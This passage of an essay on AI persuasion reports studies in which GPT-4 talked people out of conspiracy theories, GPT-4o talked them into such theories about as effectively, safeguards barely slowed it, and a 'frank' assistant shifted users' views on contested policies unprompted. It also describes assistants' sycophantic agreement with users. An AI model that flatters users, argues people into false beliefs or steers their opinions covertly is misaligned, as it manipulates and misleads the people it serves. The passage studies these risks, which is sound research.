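Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems, because assistants tend to agree with their users. If Ana tells another one that she favours rent caps, it will probably agree. A friend who disagrees with her is more useful. But all these checks take effort, and the people who most need them, such as someone in a delusional spiral, are probably the least likely to use them.

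### Correcting people without manipulating them

The best case for persuasive AI comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic.

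Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards their theory after the conversation. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The researchers later found that the effect disappeared when the AI could not use facts and evidence, so it did not come from a friendly manner or the novelty of talking to a machine.

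A sycophantic assistant would praise a conspiracy theory instead of talking someone out of it, but an assistant that can talk people out of a theory can also talk them into one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. GPT-4o argued either for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The ordinary version had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from raising belief. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that debunked it.

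Accuracy may distinguish the two uses, but the size of the effect and how much people enjoyed the conversation cannot. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. True positions have more true evidence behind them, so requiring accuracy makes false positions harder to argue for. The requirement is less useful on questions like rent caps, where plenty of true facts support each side, because an assistant can mislead Ana just by choosing among them.

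Openness about aims fills part of that gap. If an assistant tells Ana that it is about to argue against her view, or that a campaign paid for its advice, she can decide whether to listen and look for what it left out. In the experiments with labels and warnings, disclosure barely reduced influence. This suggests that an honest persuader would lose little by being open, but it also means that disclosure alone won't protect people from a dishonest one.

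People also need to be able to check what they hear. In the contest with human experts, participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims, and people in ordinary conversations don't have a professional fact-checker. An assistant can help by linking to its sources, giving the best argument on the other side, and making few enough claims for a person to check. Each of these slows it down, and making fewer claims would probably also make it less persuasive. These drawbacks are acceptable if the aim is for people to judge the evidence themselves.

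Even an assistant that meets all three conditions can be wrong. Suppose that, whenever it disagrees with a user on a factual question, one of them is right. If the assistant is right in a share p of these disagreements, and a share c of users accept its correction whether or not it is right, then

net number of users put right, per 100 disagreements = 100 × c × (2p − 1)

Suppose an assistant disagrees with 100 people, is right in 90% of those cases, and persuades half of the people whether or not it is right. It corrects 45 people and misleads 5, a net gain of 40. If it becomes more persuasive and changes 80% of their minds, the net gain rises to 64, but it misleads 8 people. On a subject where it is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in persuasiveness turns a net loss of 10 into a net loss of 16. Making an assistant more willing and able to correct people is therefore a good idea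 only where it is reliably more accurate than they are. Its errors will also push everyone who uses it in the same direction.

Naveed and Fain's experiment shows how easily a frank assistant can steer users on questions with no right answer. Participants discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective assistant changed opinions about as often as the ordinary one, but its users shifted towards opposing the proposals by 0.36 points on the opinion scale, compared with the ordinary assistant's users.

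Nobody had told the assistant to oppose anything. It may have questioned whatever people said, which would turn people against the proposals overall if most of them began in favour. In that case, a population that started out against the proposals would have moved towards supporting them. If the shift came from a leaning in the model instead, making the model less agreeable would have exposed more people to that leaning. A developer can tell these explanations apart by giving the same assistant to supporters and opponents and checking whether both groups move towards the same side.
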